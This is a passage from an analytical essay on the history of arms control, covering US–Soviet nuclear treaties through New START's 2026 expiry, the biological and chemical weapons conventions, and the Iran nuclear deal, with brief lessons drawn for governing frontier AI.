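The fifth condition, inspection that does not expose the inspected state, was barely relevant to the superpowers because the treaty required no inspections of their territory. Other members accepted safeguards that limited where inspectors could routinely go. The seventh condition, a dominant state that contributes to the arrangement and binds itself, held more fully than it had at the founding of the IAEA. The United States extended its protection to allies and gave up the right to arm them with nuclear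 weapons, which two presidents had wanted to keep, but it accepted no limit on the number of its own weapons.

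## American and Soviet limits on nuclear forces, 1972 to 2026

The United States and the Soviet Union first accepted limits on their own long-range nuclear forces on 26 May 1972. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which began in Helsinki in November 1969, produced two agreements known together as SALT I. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricted defenses against missiles and had no end date. The Interim Agreement froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years.

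President Johnson had raised the problem with the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in a secret letter of January 1967, quoted in Perkovich's *No Losers*. Johnson wrote that he was under pressure to build missile defenses and more missiles that could get through Soviet defenses. If he did, Moscow would feel compelled to respond, and both countries would spend enormous sums without becoming much safer. Moscow held back at first but had agreed to talk by July 1968. The next month Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia, and the talks fell through.

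### Why 1972

By 1972 the Soviet Union had largely caught up with the United States. It had about 1,618 launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles, counting those under construction, and the United States had 1,054, according to the State Department's (1972) letter sending the agreements to President Nixon. The United States was still ahead in bombers and was starting to put several warheads on each missile. Each country was now vulnerable to the other's nuclear forces, so additional missiles gave little advantage.

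Satellites had also made it possible to count the missiles. American Corona satellites had photographed large areas of Soviet territory since 1960, while Gambit satellites took detailed pictures of selected sites. In 1968 American analysts stated flatly that the Soviet Union had started no new intercontinental missile complexes in the past year, because they were sure Corona would have photographed them. The Space Review's *Arms control and satellites* uses declassified papers to show that the officials who ran the satellites were less sure. One wanted their representative on the negotiating team to "temper the optimism" about what the satellites could do.

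The talks in turn helped save a satellite program. In the spring of 1969 the Nixon administration canceled Hexagon, Corona's planned successor, to save money. Intelligence officials got it reinstated by showing that the American negotiating proposals depended on photographs Hexagon would take.

Neither country had a missile defense that looked likely to work against the other. American intelligence thought the Soviet Union, which had a small system around Moscow, was making limited progress. Nixon's planned system, Safeguard, was to have up to 12 sites, but in August 1969 the Senate split 50–50 on the first phase and the vice president broke the tie. Missiles with multiple warheads made defense look even less promising, because an attacker could overwhelm the interceptors. There is less evidence of Soviet doubts about missile defense. Moscow proposed a treaty limiting only defenses, but that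 would also have left it free to keep building missiles.

Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger refused to limit missile defenses without also limiting offensive missiles. Garrity and Mahan's *Nixon and Arms Control* uses White House tapes to follow the bargaining. In January 1971 Kissinger used a private channel, unknown even to the secretary of state, to offer the Soviet ambassador a treaty on defenses coupled with a freeze on new missiles. Moscow accepted the basic terms by late April. Nixon believed that his leverage depended on the Safeguard missile defense system going ahead, so he insisted that his staff quash reports that the administration doubted it.

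### Limiting what satellites could see

The ABM Treaty allowed each country two missile-defense sites, later reduced to one, with up to 100 interceptors at each. The large radars that guide interceptors were harder to limit, because similar radars give early warning of an attack or track satellites. The treaty dealt with this partly by requiring new early-warning radars to stand on the edge of a country's territory and face outward, where they would be of little use for defending the interior. A photograph could then reveal a violation without anyone having to judge the radar's purpose.

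Both agreements relied on national technical means, such as satellites, to verify compliance. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide weapons from them, although neither had to change its existing construction practices. A joint commission would discuss suspicious cases.

The Interim Agreement froze the number of missile silos and capped the number of missile submarines. Satellites could count both. The agreement did not limit bombers or the number of warheads on each missile. The United States wanted an explicit ban on mobile land-based missiles but withdrew the proposal six days before the signing.

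A ban on testing missiles with multiple warheads would have been hard to verify because such a test releases several objects in space, as American spy satellites did when they dropped their film capsules. The planned Hexagon satellite would carry four of these capsules. In October 1969, satellite officials reported that they could not find a definition that would cover the warheads but not the capsules. The ban also faced political obstacles, since the United States was about to deploy these missiles itself, and Nixon and Kissinger had rejected the idea.

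The 1972 agreement's failure to limit warheads per missile was a serious omission, because a frozen force of 1,000 missiles carries 1,000 warheads if each has one and 3,000 if each has three. Trachtenberg notes that the greatest Soviet buildup of large missiles able to destroy American forces came after 1972, and concludes that Moscow was seeking superiority. That may be right, but the agreement allowed both sides to modernize, so the buildup is better evidence of weak limits than of Soviet deception.

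### Officials who still hoped to win

American officials were seeking superiority too. According to Maurer's case study in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, Defense Secretary Melvin Laird and his deputy, David Packard, believed that American electronics would eventually produce a far better missile defense than anything the Soviet Union could build. They wanted all 12 Safeguard sites. When Congress was willing to fund only a few, they began to favor strict limits that would hold the Soviet Union to the same number.

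The United States proposed low, equal limits in April 1970, and the Soviet Union accepted the idea immediately. That summer, Laird and Packard saw signs that Congress might pay for more sites after all, and they regretted the offer. The Defense Department later pressed for four American sites to one Soviet site. Nixon and Kissinger eventually concluded that the Soviet Union would accept only equal limits.

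Laird and Packard could still hope to build defenses later, because the treaty allowed research on new kinds of defense, testing at agreed ranges, and withdrawal on six months' notice. Soviet negotiators and the American officials who wanted only a stable balance had thought a withdrawal clause unnecessary. Maurer argues that the treaty succeeded because it gave those American officials immediate limits and left their rivals in the Pentagon a chance to build defenses later.

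Maurer's evidence for the American side is good, but he acknowledges that there is little for the Soviet side. His account also changes the meaning of the second condition, that rivals do not expect to win. Laird and Packard expected to win eventually, but accepted limits because they could not win soon. An agreement built on that calculation may last only as long as the obstacles to winning do, which in this case were Congress and immature technology.

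### From satellites to inspectors

Later treaties covered more because the two sides gradually let inspectors in.

| Agreement | What it limited | How each side checked | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| **SALT I (1972)** | Missile defenses, silos, missile submarines | Satellites and other national technical means | Warheads, bombers, mobile missiles |
| **INF Treaty (1987)** | All ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Inspectors at bases and factory gates, until 2001 | Missiles on ships and aircraft |
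| **START I (1991)** | Long-range missiles and bombers, with an assumed number of warheads on each | 28 short-notice inspections a year, and exchanges of data | The actual number of warheads |
| **New START (2010)** | 700 deployed missiles and bombers, 1,550 deployed warheads | 18 inspections a year, and exchanges of data | Stored warheads, short-range weapons |

The INF Treaty began as an offer that some of its American backers did not expect Moscow to accept. Perkovich says Richard Perle, a Pentagon official, persuaded President Reagan to propose a complete ban on land-based intermediate-range missiles in 1981, partly because Congress was more likely to fund new weapons if the government seemed to be pursuing arms control. Mikhail Gorbachev surprised Washington by agreeing in 1987. The complete ban helped inspectors, since any such missile they found would be a violation.

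Under START I, each type of missile counted as carrying a fixed number of warheads, regardless of how many were actually on it. New START instead limited the warheads actually deployed, so inspectors had to visit bases and count those on individual missiles (Arms Control Association, *New START at a Glance*). They compared their counts with declarations that the two sides updated every six months.

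A few inspections can deter a good deal of cheating. Suppose a country secretly put extra warheads on a tenth of its missiles, and inspectors checked ten missiles a year at random. They would have about a 65% chance of finding at least one violation in the first year (1 − 0.9¹⁰), and 88% within two years. They would be much less likely to catch a country that cheated on only a handful of missiles, but that would hardly change the balance between two forces of this size.

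Even New START did not cover all nuclear weapons. It counted each bomber as one warhead, although a bomber can carry more. Attempts to limit nuclear weapons with ranges below 500 km failed, partly because inspectors could not reliably tell whether a short-range aircraft carried a nuclear or an ordinary bomb.

### Whether rivals need good relations

The strategist Colin Gray used to say that arms control works best when countries need it least. The INF Treaty is a clear counterexample. SALT I is harder to classify. Egel and Vaynman list it as a product of détente, the easing of tension in the 1970s, while the Arms Control Association's *Fifty Years Ago, the First Strategic Arms Limitation Talks Began* places the talks amid "severe tensions". The disagreement is partly about timing, because the Vietnam War was still going on during the talks and Nixon hoped an agreement would help improve relations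 with Moscow. Better relations may therefore have been a result of SALT I as well as a cause.

Sudden crises have damaged arms control more than lasting hostility has. The invasion of Czechoslovakia stopped the talks planned for 1968. After Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in 1979, the United States never ratified SALT II, though both sides formally observed its main limits until 1986, according to the encyclopedia entry *SALT Treaties*. The United States broke off talks on nuclear stability when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. China dropped its nuclear talks with the United States after one meeting in November 2023, citing American arms sales to Taiwan.

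Violations did not automatically end treaties either. In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the ABM Treaty did not allow one. It also broke SALT II by encrypting data from missile tests. The United States stayed in the ABM Treaty and negotiated two more agreements, and the Soviet Union addressed the violations in 1989.

### How the treaties ended

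The United States left the ABM Treaty while Russia was complying with it. By the late 1990s, supporters of missile defense thought the technology was ready and wanted protection against smaller arsenals, such as North Korea's. President Clinton tried to amend the treaty, but Russia refused. President George W. Bush gave notice of withdrawal in December 2001, and it took effect in June 2002.

The American exit from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 had mild immediate consequences. The two countries signed a short treaty on warhead numbers that May. A day after the exit, Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II, a 1993 treaty that would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles but had never come into force. The longer-term effect was more damaging, because the two countries no longer negotiated limits on missiles and defenses together. American negotiators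 afterwards refused limits on missile defense, and New START mentions the connection only in its preamble. ECNS's *China, Russia urge nuclear-weapon states to abandon Cold War mentality* (2025) reports that in May 2025 Russia and China condemned the planned American "Golden Dome" missile shield for severing the link between offensive and defensive weapons.

The INF Treaty ended after a violation. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which Russia later deployed. The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, so the United States had to rely on its own intelligence. Russia denied the charge and said that American missile-defense launchers in Romania could fire banned missiles. American officials also complained that China, which was not a party, was free to build such weapons. The United States withdrew in August 2019 and within weeks tested a missile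 with a range the treaty had banned.

Perkovich suggests that Russia may have cheated because it thought the military balance had shifted against it since 1987. He adds that such a grievance is a reason to renegotiate but doesn't justify secret cheating. The American withdrawal did little to punish Russia, which already had the missile and could now deploy it openly.

New START was the last of these treaties to end. Both countries had met its limits by February 2018. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed, but in 2021 the two countries extended the treaty for five years. In February 2023, a year into its full-scale war in Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation but said it would respect the numerical limits. From then on, each side had to monitor the other much as it had in 1972, using satellite images that showed launchers but not how many warheads each missile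 carried.

New START expired on 5 February 2026. President Trump had turned down President Putin's offer to keep observing its main limits during negotiations, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). Secretary of State Marco Rubio called instead for a new era of arms control that would include China. The United States sent Russia and China proposals for first steps, but no negotiations had begun by December.

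### The Shenzhen summit

Trump, Putin and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, met for 80 minutes in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Two sentences of Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) deal with nuclear weapons. The leaders reaffirmed that nobody can win a nuclear war and nobody should fight one, and they promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. They set no date and agreed to no limits. Putin said afterwards that the declaration had no ambitious goals, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The article also reports that Trump and Xi agreed on the value of guardrails for AI.

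Reagan and Gorbachev first endorsed the statement that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought in 1985, two years before the INF Treaty. The five recognized nuclear powers repeated it in January 2022, weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine, so endorsing it is a poor predictor of what governments do next. The five powers have also discussed nuclear matters regularly since 2010 without agreeing on any limits.

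The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) points out that Xi's published remarks did not repeat China's traditional position that it will not negotiate limits until the United States and Russia make deep cuts. This was one small sign of movement, but Trump said that when he asks the Chinese to stop building, they ask whether he will give up 2,000 weapons. He told Reuters that limits would be very hard to achieve.

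### A system for two with a third power

China had about 410 nuclear warheads in 2023, roughly a ninth of the American stockpile, and the Pentagon expects it to have more than 1,000 by 2030. The treaties from 1972 to 2010 depended on two countries accepting roughly equal limits, which is hard to extend to three. American officials think the United States must be able to deter Russia and China at the same time. If the United States insisted on as many weapons as those two combined, and Russia insisted on as many as the United States, both demands could be met only if China had none.

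Unequal limits are possible if the country with the lower limit gets something else in return. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Japan accepted six tons of battleships for every ten American tons, and the United States promised not to fortify its bases in the western Pacific. Perkovich proposes a similar trade today, in which the United States would offer to discuss limits on missile defenses in exchange for limits on missiles. That would address China's main complaint, but missile defense has strong support in both American parties.

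Inspection is also riskier for the smaller force, because a rival that learns where a few hundred missiles are has a better chance of destroying them all. Perkovich thinks China is expanding its arsenal partly to be able to survive such an attack. If so, China may become more willing to accept limits once it feels secure, as the Soviet Union did in the late 1960s. Trachtenberg expects the opposite, because he thinks the buildup serves China's aim of displacing the United States. The Soviet precedent supports the more hopeful view, but it is only one case, and the Soviet Union had a single main nuclear rival, while China has to consider India as well as the United States, and India in turn watches Pakistan.

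### The seven conditions from 1972 to 2026

| Condition | 1972 | 1987 | End of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A danger shown in public** | Present | Present | Present, but the last great crisis is a distant memory |
| **Rivals who do not expect to win** | Largely present; some officials hoped to win later | Largely present | Doubtful; all three are modernizing or expanding |
| **A shared interest in keeping others out** | Present, but not needed for these limits | The same | Stated at Shenzhen; China's own arsenal is now the issue |
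| **An input that inspectors can count** | Launchers, but not warheads | A whole class of missiles | Missiles and deployed warheads |
| **Inspection that does not expose the inspected** | Avoided by using satellites | Accepted, with specially designed methods | Methods exist; China has never accepted them for its nuclear forces |
| **A reward for those who give up the option** | Not needed; each side limited itself in return for the other's limits | The same | China would probably want compensation for unequal limits |
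| **A dominant state that pays and binds itself** | Present; both superpowers accepted limits | Present | Weak; the United States has left two treaties and let a third lapse |

The fourth and fifth conditions improved for almost forty years. In 1972 neither side could count the other's warheads, but by 2011 inspectors were checking them on individual missiles. Better verification made tighter limits possible, but it could not keep governments committed to them, and the treaties ended. The political conditions had weakened. The United States came to value its freedom to build defenses more than the ABM Treaty, Russia broke one agreement and suspended another, and the two countries could no longer treat the balance between them as the only one that mattered.

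## The biological and chemical weapons conventions

The missile treaties limited weapons that governments owned, so their inspectors only had to visit military sites and a few factory gates. Biological and chemical weapons are harder to police because companies use much of the same equipment to make medicines, pesticides and plastics. Two treaties nonetheless ban them outright. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972 has no inspectors, while the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) of 1993 lets international inspectors into private factories worldwide. Both go further than the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which banned the use of these weapons in war but let countries keep making and storing them.

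### Why the biological ban came without inspectors

Diplomats at first discussed biological and chemical weapons together. Britain suggested treating biological weapons separately in 1968, and in November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up its own, whatever other countries did. His government thought germs were too slow and unpredictable to be much use in battle, and it could already use nuclear weapons to deter attacks. It also wanted to discourage a cheap weapon that could make poorer countries far more dangerous. The Soviet Union accepted a separate biological treaty in 1971. Neither superpower was ready to give up chemical weapons, which both had stockpiled for a possible war in Europe.

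A government that has already decided to disarm has less reason to insist on inspections, especially if its rival would probably refuse them. Under the Biological Weapons Convention, a member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation.

The Soviet Union joined the treaty and then greatly expanded its biological weapons program in secret, partly inside a network of institutes and factories that passed as civilian. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a weapons accident, but they had no right to inspect the site, and scientists argued about the cause for more than a decade. Other governments learned how large the program was only when its scientists began defecting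 in 1989.

*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) correctly concludes that the lack of verification undermined the BWC. But the Soviet Union would almost certainly have refused inspectors in 1972, so the realistic alternative was no treaty. The United States would have disarmed even without one. The main drawback of a ban without verification was that other governments could neither confirm nor dispel their suspicions.

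### How the chemical ban got inspectors

Talks on a chemical treaty moved slowly for most of two decades. The Office of Technology Assessment's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), a study for the US Congress, credits the end of the Cold War with making rapid progress possible. As the risk of war in Europe faded, the superpowers' chemical stockpiles lost most of their purpose. Moscow accepted mandatory inspections in 1987, and in 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to stop making chemical weapons and destroy most of those they had.

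Iraq's large-scale use of gas in its war with Iran between 1980 and 1988 increased political support for the chemical weapons talks. In the 1991 Gulf War, Saddam Hussein also threatened to use gas on American troops. The negotiators realized that governments might soon lose interest, and they finished in September 1992.

The negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention had to regulate chemicals that industry needs. Thiodiglycol, for example, is a solvent in ballpoint pen ink, and a chemist can turn it into mustard gas in one step. The treaty therefore sorts chemicals by how dangerous they are and how much industry uses them. Companies report what they make, and inspectors visit plants that produce more than a set amount.

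| Type of chemical | Commercial use | Yearly output that allows inspection | Notice of a routine visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Warfare agents and their final ingredients** | Little or none | 10 kg | 24 hours |
| **Other key ingredients and possible agents** | Low to moderate | 10 kg to 10 tonnes | 48 hours |
| **Older agents and more common ingredients** | High | 200 tonnes | 120 hours |
| **Many other organic chemicals** | High | 200 tonnes | 120 hours |

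Any member can also demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site, declared or undeclared, in another member country. The host cannot refuse, and inspectors need to give only 12 hours' notice.

### What the chemical industry wanted

American chemical companies had once fought this kind of treaty. Some had made poison gas during the First World War, and the industry successfully lobbied the Senate against the Geneva Protocol, which the United States did not ratify until 1975. During the Vietnam War, the industry learned from public anger over napalm and the herbicide Agent Orange that military work could ruin its reputation.

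In 1978 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose members owned more than 90% of American production capacity, began to support a ban on chemical weapons. Its members no longer made them, so they had no sales to lose. They also expected to get better rules by helping to write them, and they knew that opposing a ban would look terrible. In 1989 companies representing about 95% of the world's capacity met diplomats from more than 60 countries in Canberra, and an industry group then advised the negotiators regularly. Will Carpenter, who led the American association's work on the treaty, said the companies had managed "to bring the diplomats to reality" about what inspections would involve.

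Governments also tested the procedures at working plants. The Conference on Disarmament, where the talks took place, lists among its papers an Australian report from February 1992 on a trial inspection of a chemical facility.

The companies' main worry was that inspectors from rival countries would steal trade secrets. The treaty limits the length of most routine inspections, and the limit is 24 hours for the two most common types of plant. A government can negotiate an agreement on what inspectors may see at a particular site, and companies can cover sensitive equipment. At some plants, inspectors have only "managed access", which means the host can restrict what they see but must try to satisfy their concerns another way. The Office of Technology Assessment thought that with good preparation, the inspections would add only slightly to the existing risk of industrial espionage.

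Military secrets were a bigger obstacle than commercial ones. In June 1991 the chemical industry proposed random inspections of every plant able to make chemical weapons or their ingredients. This would have spread the burden beyond the mostly Western plants that made the listed chemicals, and made it riskier for a government to hide weapons work in an ordinary factory. The US government liked the idea until it realized that inspectors might visit sensitive military sites. It then helped narrow the proposal, as did some developing countries.

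Some American businesses were not persuaded. At a Senate Foreign Relations Committee hearing in April 1997, recorded in *Chemical Weapons Convention*, opponents warned of heavy costs, unconstitutional searches and spying by foreign competitors. The Senate approved the treaty later that month.

### The biological protocol that the United States rejected

From 1995, BWC members tried to add a protocol with declarations, visits and investigations, using the chemical treaty as their model. By July 2001 they had a 218-page draft, and some fifty countries, nearly all of those taking part, supported finishing the talks, according to the Acronym Institute. On 25 July the United States rejected the draft and said no changes could fix it. The American negotiator, Donald Mahley, explained why in *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001).

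Mahley mainly argued that the chemical model does not work for biology. The ingredients of chemical weapons are toxic and corrosive, so the plants that make them are few and easy to recognize. Governments can declare all of these plants, and an undeclared one is suspicious. Almost any sizable biological facility, by contrast, could do weapons work. The United States alone had thousands of them, perhaps tens of thousands, and the list kept changing. The protocol would therefore have covered an almost random selection of facilities, and inspectors would have visited only some of those.

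Suppose a country has 10,000 relevant facilities, declares 1,000 and receives 100 visits a year. A facility picked at random has a 1% chance of a visit in any year and about a 10% chance over ten years. If the government hid its weapons work in an undeclared facility, that facility would receive no routine visits.

Mahley also thought the visits would do harm. The United States had the largest declared program of defense against biological weapons, and inspectors might learn its weak points. Drug and biotechnology companies could lose secrets through ordinary details such as the layout of a production line or a plant's total capacity, which shows how big a market the company expects. A company that hid these details from inspectors might look guilty, and competitors could exploit the suspicion. Some countries also wanted the protocol to end existing controls on biological exports, and Mahley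 doubted that the Senate would ratify the result.

Supporters replied that routine visits did not need to find weapons. They hoped declarations, visits and investigations together would make a government less confident that it could hide a program. James Leonard, a former American ambassador, told Congress that finishing the protocol, despite its flaws, would improve American security, according to the introduction to Mahley's *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2001).

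Mahley was probably right about routine visits. His argument is weaker against investigations of a specific suspicion, because these don't depend on a complete list of facilities. Other governments had no right to investigate after the Sverdlovsk leak, although even with that right, the Soviet Union could have delayed their inspectors until little evidence remained.

The United States promised other ideas, but the BWC still has no inspectorate. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes a working group with verification on its agenda and five negotiating days left after August to finish its recommendations for a 2027 conference. Its members still disagree about export controls, as they did in 2001.

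### What the chemical inspectors achieved

The CWC came into force in 1997 and established the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the inspections. By July 2023 its inspectors had verified the destruction of every declared stockpile, 72,304 tonnes in total, according to the OPCW (2023). The treaty has 193 members, and only Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan have not joined.

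The Chemical Weapons Convention has eliminated a larger declared arsenal than any other treaty. But nearly all of that arsenal belonged to Russia and the United States, which had agreed to destroy most of their stocks before the treaty existed. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Completes Landmark CWC Destruction* reports that Russia had declared roughly 40,000 tonnes and the United States nearly 30,000. The United States finished destroying its stocks 11 years after the latest date the treaty allowed.

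In Syria, as in Iraq before 1991, inspectors struggled to find what the government had not declared. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 under threat of American air strikes, after a sarin attack near Damascus that killed hundreds of people and by some counts more than 1,400. Inspectors oversaw the removal of about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals, but President Bashar al-Assad's forces went on using sarin and chlorine. The OPCW suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021. Wasil (2024) explains in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* that the agency depends on the Security Council for stronger action, and Russia protected Syria there.

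Assad fell in December 2024. The new government gave inspectors more than 100,000 pages of documents and let them into sites they had never been able to enter. In May 2026 the inspectors found a large number of undeclared weapons, and in August they verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). Inspectors had suspected for years that Syria's declaration was incomplete, but they could find these bombs only after the government changed. Russia still accuses the OPCW of politicizing its work in Syria, as The National's *Syria begins destroying chemical weapon materials in break with Assad era* (2026) reports.

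Russia is now the most serious case. In the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (November 2026), the British government accuses Russia of using a Novichok nerve agent in England in 2018 and against the opposition leader Alexei Navalny in 2020. It also says Russian troops are using riot-control agents as weapons in Ukraine, which the treaty forbids. Russia denies such charges. It lost its seat on the OPCW's Executive Council in 2023, but Britain is still asking for the agency to formally identify who is responsible for the attacks in Ukraine.

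No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever demanded a challenge inspection, even of Syria or Russia. After the 2018 poisoning, Britain asked the OPCW to confirm which nerve agent was used, but did not demand access to Russian sites. A government that demands a challenge inspection may have to reveal what its spies know, and it would be embarrassed if inspectors found nothing. Routine inspections are also rare. In its statement, Britain welcomed a return to 241 industry inspections a year, but the world has tens of thousands of chemical plants, so an ordinary plant's chance of a visit is about as low as Mahley feared for biology. The chemical system works better mainly because few plants make the most dangerous chemicals, and inspectors can visit those more often.

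### What this means for private firms

The CWC shows that private ownership is not in itself a barrier to arms control. This matters for AI because some critics argue that arms control cannot easily reach a technology that companies develop. Treaties bind governments, so each CWC member had to pass laws that made companies file reports and admit inspectors. In the United States, this raised difficult questions about the constitutional limits on searches, but the country still ratified the treaty.

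Whether companies cooperate seems to depend largely on what they sell. The American chemical industry opposed a treaty when some of its members made poison gas and supported one when they no longer did. Frontier AI developers are more like the industry when it opposed a treaty, because a limit on the most capable models would restrict their main product. Their secrets may also be harder to hide from inspectors than chemical equipment, which can be covered with a sheet. But only a handful of companies work at the frontier of AI, while the United States had about 20,000 chemical plants, so finding and consulting them would be much easier.

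### The seven conditions in 1972 and 1993

| Condition | Biological ban, 1972 | Chemical ban, 1993 |
|---|---|---|
| **A danger shown in public** | Weak; few people had seen these weapons used | Strong, after the First World War and the Iran–Iraq war |
| **Rivals who do not expect to win** | True of the United States; the Soviet Union secretly kept going | Largely present; both superpowers were giving up their stocks |
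| **A shared interest in keeping others out** | Present | Strong after Iraq's attacks |
| **An input that inspectors can count** | Absent; a small sample can grow into a large stock | Present for stockpiles and the main ingredients |
| **Inspection that does not expose the inspected** | Avoided by having no inspectors | Eased by managed access |
| **A reward for those who give up the option** | Weak; a promise of scientific exchange | Moderate; easier trade in listed chemicals |
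| **A dominant state that pays and binds itself** | The United States disarmed first | Strong; the United States accepted the same rules as everyone else |

The BWC shows that states can agree to a ban without something to count or a safe way to inspect it. The United States was willing to sign because it thought it was giving up very little. Governments are unlikely to think the same about giving up a technology they consider decisive.

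The CWC met more of the conditions than any earlier case, several of them within a few years of each other. The timing gives some evidence that the most important was the superpowers' decision that they could do without their own chemical weapons. Iraq was using gas on a large scale by 1984, but the negotiators did not finish until eight years later, after both superpowers had made that decision.

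## The Iran nuclear deal after the United States left it

The United States remains in both the biological and chemical weapons conventions, but it left the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran after less than three years, while inspectors were reporting that Iran was complying. Britain, France, Germany, the European Union, Russia and China all stayed in, so the deal is a fair test of what other members can preserve when the dominant state leaves.

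### What the deal required

Iran had built enrichment plants in secret, and in 2006 the UN Security Council ordered it to stop enriching uranium. Under the *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2015), Iran instead accepted limits on enrichment, and the other parties agreed to lift nuclear-related sanctions once the IAEA confirmed the limits were in place. The IAEA did so in January 2016, and the durations of most of the restrictions in the deal's *Annex I* were counted from that date.

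| Subject | Terms | Expiry |
|---|---|---|
| **Centrifuges at Natanz, the main plant** | At most 5,060, all of the oldest type | January 2026 |
| **Enrichment level** | At most 3.67% uranium-235 | January 2031 |
| **Stockpile** | At most 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride, which contains 202.8 kg of uranium | January 2031 |
| **Fordow, an underground plant** | No enrichment and no nuclear material | January 2031 |
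| **Inspectors' access to Natanz** | Daily, if they ask | January 2031 |
| **Centrifuge rotors** | Inspectors count and monitor all of them | January 2036 |
| **Uranium ore concentrate** | Inspectors monitor all of it | January 2041 |

Enriching uranium to 3.67% takes more than half of the centrifuge work needed to reach the 90% typical of weapons, and enriching it to 60% takes nearly all of that work. The cap on the stockpile therefore mattered as much as the cap on enrichment. The permitted stockpile contained about 7.4 kg of uranium-235, less than a third of the 25 kg that the IAEA treats as enough for a first bomb.

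Iran also agreed to apply the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access. If inspectors suspected nuclear work at an undeclared site, Iran had 14 days to satisfy them. If it did not, a commission of the eight parties had 7 days to advise on a solution, by consensus or by five votes, and Iran then had 3 days to carry it out. The United States, the three European governments and the EU together had five votes, so Russia and China could not block a decision against Iran. After the United States left, the Europeans had four votes, one short of the number needed.

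UN sanctions could return through a procedure known as snapback. If a party complained that Iran was seriously in breach and talks did not settle the matter, the Security Council had 30 days to pass a resolution keeping the sanctions lifted. If it did not pass one, the sanctions came back, so a single veto could restore them. In 1946 Baruch had wanted to abolish the veto over punishment, and snapback came close to doing that without requiring any government to give up its veto.

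The American promise was easier to reverse, because the United States agreed to stop applying its main sanctions but left the underlying laws in place. A later president could therefore restore the sanctions without Congress. Iran warned in the text that it would treat renewed American sanctions as grounds to stop complying "in whole or in part".

### The withdrawal and the missing reward

In March 2018 the IAEA's director general, Yukiya Amano, told the agency's board that Iran was implementing its commitments and that inspectors had reached every site they needed to visit (excerpts in IAEA, 2018). President Trump announced the American withdrawal on 8 May. According to UN News' *Iran deal represents 'significant verification gain'* (2018), he called the deal's expiry dates "totally unacceptable" but did not claim that Iran had broken it. Amano confirmed again the next day that Iran was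 complying (*Statement by IAEA Director General Yukiya Amano*, 2018). Trump's government expected heavier sanctions to produce a better agreement that also covered missiles and Iran's support for armed groups.

The American sanctions that returned in August and November 2018 also applied to foreign companies. A European bank that handled Iranian payments could lose access to the American financial system. The French oil company Total said that American banks took part in more than 90% of its financing, and it gave up a large gas project in Iran. The EU made it illegal for European companies to obey the American sanctions, but a company could say it was leaving Iran for commercial reasons. Most companies had far more to lose in the United States than in Iran.

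In January 2019 Britain, France and Germany set up INSTEX, a payment channel meant to work without moving money in or out of Iran. A European company that sold medicine to Iran would collect payment from another European company that had bought Iranian goods. The accounts could balance only if Europe bought enough from Iran, but Iran's main export was oil, which the channel did not handle. INSTEX completed one transaction, a shipment of medical goods in March 2020, and its owners closed it in 2023. The three governments blamed Iran for blocking further business. They may have been partly right, but a channel for food and medicine could not have replaced Iran's oil income.

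The remaining members had more success at the United Nations. In August 2020 the United States tried to trigger snapback itself, but 13 of the 15 Security Council members refused to recognize its right to do so because it had left the deal. The United States had lost its formal powers under the agreement but kept its influence over foreign banks, which mattered more to Iran.

### How Iran exceeded the limits

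Iran stayed within the main limits for about a year. In May 2019, after the United States stopped exempting the largest buyers of Iranian oil from sanctions, Iran announced that it would drop its commitments in steps unless Europe restored Iran's oil sales and banking links. In July it exceeded both the 300 kg and the 3.67% limits, and in November it resumed enrichment at Fordow. In January 2020 it stopped observing the limit on centrifuges.

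Inspections continued after Iran stopped observing the deal's limits. In September 2020 the agency was still verifying Iran's declared material and had just visited a suspected site under the Additional Protocol, according to Crisis Group. That December, after the assassination of the nuclear scientist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, Iran's parliament passed a law requiring the government to expand enrichment and reduce inspections. Iran began enriching uranium to 20% in January 2021 and stopped applying the protocol in February. In April, days after sabotage at Natanz, it began enriching to 60%.

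From February 2021, the agency could only estimate the total stockpile. The 2024 figure below appears in a UN report on the deal, and the June 2025 figure appears in the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026).

| Date | Total enriched uranium | Of which enriched to 60% |
|---|---|---|
| **Limit under the deal** | 202.8 kg | None |
| **February 2021** | About 3,000 kg | None |
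| **May 2024** | 6,201.3 kg | 144.1 kg |
| **June 2025** | 9,874.9 kg | 440.9 kg |

Inspectors had verified all but 8 kg of the 60% enriched uranium in the last row. The full amount contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten times what the agency counts as enough for one bomb.

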